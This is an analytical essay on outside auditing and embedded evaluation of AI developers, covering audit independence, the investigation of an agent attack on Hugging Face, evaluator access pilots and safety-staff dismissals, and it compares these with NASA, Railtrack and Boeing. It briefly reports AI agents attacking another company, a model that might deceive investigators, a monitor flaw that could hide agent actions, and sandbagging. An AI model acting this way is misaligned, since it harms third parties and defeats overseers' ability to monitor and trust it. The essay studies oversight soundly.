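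In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended limited assurance as a minimum for advanced AI generally and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 if significant investment began soon, and very high assurance by the end of that year. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance and $1 million or more for moderate assurance. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company the size of OpenAI could easily afford this, and is more likely to object to what the auditors would see than to the cost.

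### Keeping the auditor independent

A separate organisation can still depend on its client's money. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a developer they audit, restrict the consulting that audit firms can sell to it, and make people wait before moving between an audit firm and the developer. They would also prohibit fees that depend on the audit's result and, for high assurance, require someone other than the developer to pay.

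Other industries also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. This rule is hard to apply in AI because there are so few leading developers. If an audit firm's only income were equal fees from six of them, each would provide about 17%. The firm would need at least seven such clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to reach 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher in AI, or that audit firms may need other kinds of work.

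Many experts who could audit AI developers own shares in one or recently worked for one. Excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. One compromise is to let recent employees do narrow technical jobs within an audit that someone else leads. That seems sensible, though a lead auditor who understands less than they do may end up repeating their conclusions.

None of these rules guarantees access, and even an unpaid evaluator may fear losing it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields. If Larkfield withheld the records of one training run without a good reason, its auditor would count the refusal against it instead of only noting that the records were missing.

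A refusal would then hurt Larkfield as well as the auditor, much as withholding a model would hurt Larkfield if it needed approval before a release. But this only works if somebody cares about the auditor's conclusion. A developer with eager customers and no legal duty to pass an audit might prefer a bad mark to an embarrassing disclosure.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

Although it had no obligation to do so, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate after the attack on Hugging Face: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 26 August 2026 they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they spent six days on site.

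OpenAI confined METR's investigation to the week of the attack, though the wider episode had lasted two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages on the one week. Anyone who wants to know what happened in the other weeks therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI.

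Even one week produced too much material to read. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people, each reading one a minute, would have needed about 49 eight-hour days. The investigators wrote that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).

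OpenAI thus supplied the evidence, the premises and the main tool for examining the evidence. Wijk said the main problem with the AI analysis was that "it was very credulous", and that it was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was studying. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks future investigators probably will have one.

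Another developer's model might have been safer to use, since it would not have been involved in the attack. But OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to send its internal records to a competitor's machines. An investigator could avoid this problem by running its own copy of an openly available model on the developer's premises, if such a model were good enough for the work.

The investigation was useful despite these limits. The Indian Express called the result the most comprehensive account of the incident so far, and the investigators OpenAI had let in were willing to reveal details that embarrassed the company. They could describe much of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned during that week, but they could not give a similar account of the preceding weeks or vouch fully for their own analysis.

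Finding the cause of such behaviour requires still more access. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder. They would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data to see whether training had taught the models to behave that way. Training data is among a developer's most valuable secrets, so a company would be slowest to give access to it.

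### A second team, and what it could publish

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood were also testing a different arrangement with OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents, and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building. These details come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

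The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every one that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this claim. Outsiders without the code would probably have had little chance of finding such flaws. OpenAI's own engineers could have found them, but evidently missed some.

The researchers who saw OpenAI's code knew more about the company but could tell the public less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. In METR's report on the four developers earlier in the year, METR could tell readers that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

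OpenAI had an understandable reason for this restriction. A detailed account of how to evade a monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it, perhaps including future models trained on the account. But the restriction also makes it hard for others to judge whether the fixes are adequate. A developer could reduce this problem by paying the evaluators to return after the repairs and letting them publish a yes or no on whether each weakness was fixed.

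### Employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. Anthropic also committed to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" regardless of what its competitors did, according to a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The same day, Altman wrote that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

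The wording matters because employees' access isn't limited to a fixed list. An employee can follow a strange result from one team to another, read an old discussion and ask a colleague what it meant, while an outside auditor normally has to know what to request. Grossman and Hart's work on incomplete contracts is relevant here, since employee-like access would let the evaluator see many of the things that nobody thought to put in a contract.

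It may also be more practical to bring evaluators to the models than to send models to the evaluators, because a handover between organisations can fail. For example, misconfigured tests run with an outside contractor let AI models reach real companies' systems.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will run two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings.

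Apollo Research has the longest stay inside an AI developer that either party has described in detail. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and examine whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. OpenAI will provide materials including code, datasets, training results and intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property.

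Apollo's pilot resembles a moderate-assurance audit in its length and some of its access, but it is much narrower. It covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and doesn't try to assess the company as a whole.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

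This is some way short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomes the pilots as valuable and voluntary, but argues that they don't fulfil the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention what Altman said in September. He hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger. They may, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

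The limits on conversation may matter more than those on documents. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio, if anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly would therefore have to reveal it to OpenAI first. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally.

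A list of approved interviewees can easily miss the people who know about a problem. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 employees, ten of whom know that someone switched off an important monitor, and it approves 20 employees for interviews. If it chose the 20 at random, the chance of including any of the ten would be about one in ten. Larkfield would presumably do better than chance by approving people who worked on the systems in question. But it can't deliberately include the ten unless its managers know what those employees know, in which case it might leave them out.

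### Publication as a substitute for power

The evaluators cannot compel OpenAI to answer, so they have negotiated the right to describe what it refused. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo considers a similar right essential to its pilot. These terms discourage OpenAI from refusing, because a long list of declined requests would look bad, but the effect may be weak if journalists and customers do not read the list.

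OpenAI keeps considerable control over the rest of what Transluce publishes. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model, so the public won't learn anything from this pilot about the kind of model that caused the trouble in July.

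Transluce will, however, send its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and can appeal to the committee in a dispute over access or redactions. This could be the most useful part of the arrangement. Transluce could investigate for the committee, which has no known investigators, and the committee could use its authority to act on the findings, which Transluce cannot do. No one would have to move to a new company. For this to work regularly, the committee would need the power to commission such studies itself, instead of receiving only those that managers had agreed to.

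### Three dismissals

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the attack. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, was working on commitments among several companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

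OpenAI first said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. On 8 October they replied in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that close contact with METR was necessary to build trust while OpenAI was still developing its policies for an unprecedented investigation.

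In the letter, Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that she had asked the company to remove that access, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a press article about new models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

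Korbak wrote in a post that OpenAI had told him, without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed he was actually fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

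OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it had never dismissed anyone for speaking up. They gave no further details, saying that they generally keep employment matters private.

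Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not described the further breach and the three may not know everything the investigators considered. An employer has a legitimate interest in controlling what information leaves the company, since a single document shared carelessly could reveal a method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But a company that wanted to discourage awkward conversations with evaluators could give the same explanation.

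The dispute affects evaluators whichever side is right. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, the careful ones will say less, and the evaluators won't know what they have missed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would take very little effort to write, and would also help OpenAI if it ever had to show that someone had broken them.

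They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations it signed in November. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI used the dismissals to reduce access. It now restricts which employees some assessors may speak to freely, but it may have planned this before the dismissals, and companies had other reasons to be wary of evaluators. Reuters, in the article carried by The Straits Times, reports that developers feared evaluators might take secrets to their rivals.

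### Who could guarantee access?

Each of these arrangements depends on the consent of a single company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises and help developers test models before release. According to ETV Bharat, the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and are considering whether it should also assess models.

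The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies intend to proceed without government oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, already evaluates models, but people in the industry doubt that it has the expertise or money to keep up. ETV Bharat's account does not name a source of funding for the new authority. If the three companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a third of the authority's income, more than twice the highest share that auditors in other fields usually accept from one client. Each company would presumably also decide what the authority could see and be free to leave unless a contract prevented it.

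A common body would still have advantages over separate contracts. It could ask every member for the same access, so a company that gave less would stand out. A developer that left after a dispute would also have to explain its departure to two competitors and the public, whereas it can let a six-week pilot lapse without explanation.

Meta objects to the idea of outside evaluators and auditors. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The company argues that no single private or public entity should govern AI oversight and that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, likewise regards safety as an engineering problem for companies to solve.

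Meta's position has some merit. A body founded by three competitors could write standards that suit their own methods, and a mistake in a common standard would affect every company that followed it. A company's own engineers also know its systems best. But the position assumes that a developer will bear the consequences of its own failures, and the attack in July hit Hugging Face instead. It also gives outsiders no way to tell a responsible developer from one that only claims to be.

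Meta has nevertheless accepted outside auditors in a looser form by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, legally unenforceable agreement covering internal controls and outside auditors. A signatory that stopped admitting auditors might anger the president but could not be sued for breaking the accord. If each company also hires and pays its own auditor, the usual conflict of interest will remain.

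Secure enclaves could make companies less reluctant to give outside evaluators access to their models. An enclave is a protected part of a computer where evaluators could test a model without being able to copy it and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with OpenMined, which makes software for the purpose, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses. Enclaves would weaken the argument that access endangers trade secrets, but they would not help with staff interviews or with a developer that doesn't want to know what evaluators would find.

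American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for these companies' auditors and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members, so that no single government or company controlled it. A listed company can replace an auditor it dislikes but must hire another. If the law treated AI developers the same way, a developer that dismissed its evaluators over a harsh report would have to open its records to their successors.

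## Safety functions separated in other industries

Outside evaluators have investigated AI developers too few times to show how such arrangements usually fail. Spaceflight, railways and aircraft manufacturing have longer records because governments investigate their fatal accidents and publish the results. The investigators have often asked who paid the safety staff and who knew the equipment's condition.

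### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing and damaged its heat shield. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

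NASA had safety offices at its headquarters and at each of its space flight centres. But the shuttle programme, which ran the flights, bought safety services from the centres, so its budget affected how much safety work they did. The safety staff depended for their livelihoods on the managers they were supposed to check. One division chief in Houston worked for his centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters that covered his own activities.

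The safety staff also couldn't do their own detailed analyses. They could approve the programme's engineering work or argue against it in meetings where the other side almost always had more information.

After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give its head that authority, and the programmes still funded safety staff elsewhere. Congress's auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when the shuttle Columbia launched for the last time 13 years later.

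While Columbia was in orbit, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence most likely to show it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. Larkfield's nonprofit would face the same problem as the engineers if releases went ahead unless it objected.

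The engineers also lacked experience with the tool they used to estimate the damage. Boeing, a contractor on the shuttle, had recently moved this work from California to Houston. The shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase risk, because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The work stayed within Boeing but lost much of its expertise in the move. Columbia's flight was the first that the Houston engineers analysed without guidance from California. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the tool could model, but nobody asked the California engineers for help.

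These findings complicate the newsletter Hyperdimensional's argument for integration, which cites the shuttle disasters. The board found that NASA had separated system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, and that system safety engineering was too weak to influence design. But it also found that the safety staff's dependence on the programme's money hampered them as independent advisers. They therefore needed closer contact with the engineers as well as more independence from the managers.

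### NASA's technical authority

The board recommended that NASA create an independent authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by Warwick.

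The board had looked for organisations that already worked this way. One was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches the corporation had verified, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, though differences between the rockets may explain part of the gap. Another was the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the engineers responsible for the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, and headquarters staff regularly rotate into the field. Both organisations kept their checkers separate from people with deadlines while keeping them involved in engineering.

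NASA at first gave the new authority to individuals called technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. They didn't report to programme managers, and headquarters paid for their work. On matters of human safety, their authority equalled a programme manager's, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters. A new Engineering and Safety Center helped them with analysis and provided independent testing and review (NASA, 2004).

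By early 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA was already replacing this system, in which the warrant holders formed a virtual organisation alongside the engineering departments. NASA now wanted each requirement to belong to the department that understood the subject rather than to one person, and hoped this would make responsibility clearer. It gave the authority to the engineering departments at its centres and to a chief engineer for each project. Griffin still had to write to his managers again to explain who owned which requirements.

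NASA's revision moved authority over the safety requirements closer to the people with the technical knowledge. Colleagues in the same department would now check one another's work, but programme managers, who had deadlines to meet, still could not change the requirements. The engineering departments reported to the administrator through the directors of their centres, and the programme managers reported through a separate line. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety staff certified that the manager had complied.

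The revised design has lasted. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters. NASA left their structure and independent funding unchanged after a review (NASA, 2018) and kept technical authority in its governance directive (NASA, 2023).

It is hard to say whether the reform made the shuttle safer. The shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. But two of its first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and even at that rate, there was about a two in three chance that all 22 would return safely. NASA had also reduced the shedding of foam and begun to inspect the heat shield in orbit, which could also have made the flights safer.

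### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

NASA's safety staff were too close to the programme they checked, but Britain's railways had almost the opposite problem. When the government privatised the railways in the 1990s, Railtrack took over the track, and separate private companies maintained it under contract. Many engineers from British Rail, the former state operator, went to those companies. According to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004), Railtrack paid fixed prices under "closed book" contracts, so it had no clear idea what work it was getting for its money. It had also failed to set up a register of the condition of its track and other assets.

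On 17 October 2000 a rail broke near Hatfield, north of London, under a train travelling at 185 km/h. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The rail contained many fatigue cracks, a problem that British Rail's researchers had studied in the 1970s. A letter in December 1999 had warned that Railtrack's standards did not guard well enough against such cracks.

The official account took almost six years to appear, partly because the investigators could not publish a final report while prosecutions were possible, according to HSE's *RECOMMENDATIONS BY THE HATFIELD INVESTIGATION BOARD*. The investigators found that the maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had failed to manage the inspection and repair of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. A court eventually reduced Balfour Beatty's fine from £10 million to £7.5 million, according to Building.

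Roger Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes investigators' interviews with the Railtrack staff who were supposed to check the contractor. One manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". Better contracts could have given these managers every inspection record, but not the expertise to recognise which records showed a danger.

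Railtrack's ignorance also made it too cautious after the Hatfield accident. It didn't know which other rails might break, so it imposed speed restrictions across much of the network. The share of trains arriving on time fell from 88% before the accident to an average of 77% afterwards. The National Audit Office reports that the government and regulators considered the restrictions understandable but too widespread and prolonged, and that fear of prosecution also contributed to them. A safety committee that can't judge the evidence could similarly approve a dangerous model and then, after an accident, block safe ones.

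Railtrack went into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. Its poor records helped deter potential buyers, who could not tell what needed repair or how much the repairs would cost.

Kemp blames the structure of the industry more than the contractor. These cracks depend on the train's wheel size, suspension and braking as well as on the track. After privatisation, different companies made decisions about trains and track under strict commercial contracts, which discouraged their engineers from meeting to work out a compromise. Nobody below the government's transport department had an overall view of how trains and track affected each other.

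But Kemp doesn't think separate ownership is dangerous in itself. Airlines, airports and air traffic control are often separate organisations, and flying is very safe. British Rail, which had run the whole railway, had not asked its train designers to prevent these cracks either. Track replacement had also been declining for about 15 years before the accident, starting well before privatisation.

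### Network Rail takes maintenance back

Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over from Railtrack in October 2002. A year later, Network Rail (2003) announced that it would bring all maintenance in-house, ending an arrangement with seven contractors across 20 contract areas. It expected more consistent standards, lower costs and safer working conditions. MPs heard that contractors in the same part of the country had charged very different amounts for maintenance, and that their contracts gave them little incentive to respond quickly to incidents (Hansard (2003)). The change would allow Network Rail to assess the track and decide for itself what work to do.

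Besides new rules, the change required a transfer of staff to Network Rail, which planned to take on about 18,500 employees. By July 2004, about 16,000 had moved, along with 600 depots and 11 training centres, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*.

When Network Rail brought work back in-house, it left renewals, such as replacing worn-out track, to outside firms because this was specialist work and several suppliers competed for it. An AI developer could similarly buy safety tests that many firms can perform and keep in-house the work that depends on knowing its own models.

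Broken rails later fell from a 40-year average of 750 a year to about 150, according to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*. This drop can't all be attributed to in-house maintenance, because Network Rail also replaced and ground far more rail than its predecessors had, with much larger subsidies. Performance had also begun to improve before most of the maintenance staff arrived. In the last three months of 2003, the delays that Network Rail caused were 26% lower than a year earlier.

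Employing the workers did not give Network Rail all the knowledge it needed. An audit for ORR, the rail regulator, found in 2004 that accurate reports on the condition of the track still relied on what individual engineers knew. On 23 February 2007 a train derailed at faulty points at Grayrigg, in Cumbria, and one passenger died. Network Rail, which by then did its own maintenance, had missed an inspection there. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports the official finding that the company had "an incomplete understanding" of how to design, inspect and maintain a component of the points.

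### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe, lets manufacturers' employees do much of that work. At Boeing, these employees act for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement makes sense because the people who design an aircraft understand it better than visiting officials do, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough engineers to replace them.

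In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. A House Transportation Committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of important problems and not told the agency. For example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic.

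In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the FAA representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These representatives had the access and expertise that Railtrack's managers lacked, but their careers depended on the company whose aircraft they were certifying. Independence was not assured at the FAA either, where the committee found that managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

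Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but penalised interference with these employees and tightened the FAA's supervision. Boeing also changed how it managed them. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that this change had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

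Evaluators inside AI developers face the same pressure if their managers decide their pay. An outside body could set their pay while they kept working inside the company, which would remove this pressure and let them keep their access.

### The sale and return of Boeing's fuselage plant

Boeing also tried separating production. In 2005 it sold its factory in Wichita, Kansas, to an investment firm, which turned it into Spirit AeroSystems. Spirit kept making the 737's fuselage, and Boeing remained its largest customer. This work is safety-critical because a badly built fuselage can kill passengers, though it isn't the work of a safety team.

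On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with faulty rivets near the panel. Workers at Boeing's factory opened the panel so that Spirit's staff could repair the rivets, and someone then closed the panel without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the panel's removal. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision.

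Boeing agreed in July 2024 to buy Spirit back for $4.7 billion in shares and completed the purchase in December 2025. It said common ownership would let it combine the two companies' safety and quality systems and give their workers the same priorities. That is a plausible remedy for defects passed between factories, because a supplier under pressure to deliver may send faulty work on for its customer to fix.

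However, the accident doesn't prove that the 2005 sale was a mistake. The faulty rivets came from Spirit, but the missing bolts and record were failures inside Boeing's own factory, where common ownership would not necessarily have helped. In March 2024, long before it owned the Wichita plant again, Boeing also began inspecting fuselages there before accepting them, so any later improvement in quality could be partly due to those inspections.

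### Independence or knowledge?

Boeing's FAA representatives are the clearest example of a safety function that lacked independence. They already knew things that the regulator needed to hear, so more information would have helped little. Railtrack is the clearest example of one that lacked knowledge. It was a separate company and its contractors answered to it, but it didn't have good records or enough people who could interpret them. NASA's safety staff lacked both independence and knowledge, because the programme controlled their funding and had most of the analytic capacity. At Spirit and Boeing, the problems came mainly from poor coordination and record-keeping.

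OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks more like Railtrack than like NASA's old safety offices because it has formal authority but no known staff. Giving it more power would not correct that weakness. Evaluators who report to a developer's head of research are closer to Boeing's representatives. They have good access, but their manager can affect their careers, and more computing power would not change that.

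NASA changed who funded and directed its technical authorities but eventually put them back in the engineering departments. Network Rail brought maintenance staff inside the company, and Congress left Boeing's representatives where they were and tried to protect them. None of these repairs simply moved a safety unit further away, so they give some support to Caputo's proposal for a protected unit inside the developer, though they don't show that such a unit would be protected enough.

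### Limits of the comparison

These few cases are well documented because something went wrong. Suppose 200 companies contract out their safety work, another 200 do it themselves, and two companies in each group have a fatal accident. Investigators might find serious faults in the contracts at the first two companies and pressure from managers on staff at the other two. Both findings could be correct even though the two arrangements were equally dangerous. The Columbia board's successful examples don't solve this problem, because the board chose them for their success.

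These industries also had established engineering standards. Track inspectors know what a fatigue crack looks like, and an engineer who refuses to waive a written requirement can point to it. AI evaluators have few such agreed standards, so they rely more on their own judgement. This makes knowledge of the models more valuable and strengthens the case for keeping evaluators close to the developer. But a manager can dispute a judgement more easily than a measurement, so evaluators need more protection from pressure than track inspectors do.

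AI models also change much faster than railways or aircraft. The shuttle flew for 30 years, long enough for NASA to try one form of technical authority, find it awkward and replace it. An AI developer may train several generations of models in the time such a reform takes.

Finally, unlike a cracked rail, an AI model may sandbag, deliberately underperforming to appear safer during an inspection. Detecting this requires much more from the developer than the records Railtrack could have requested from its contractors.
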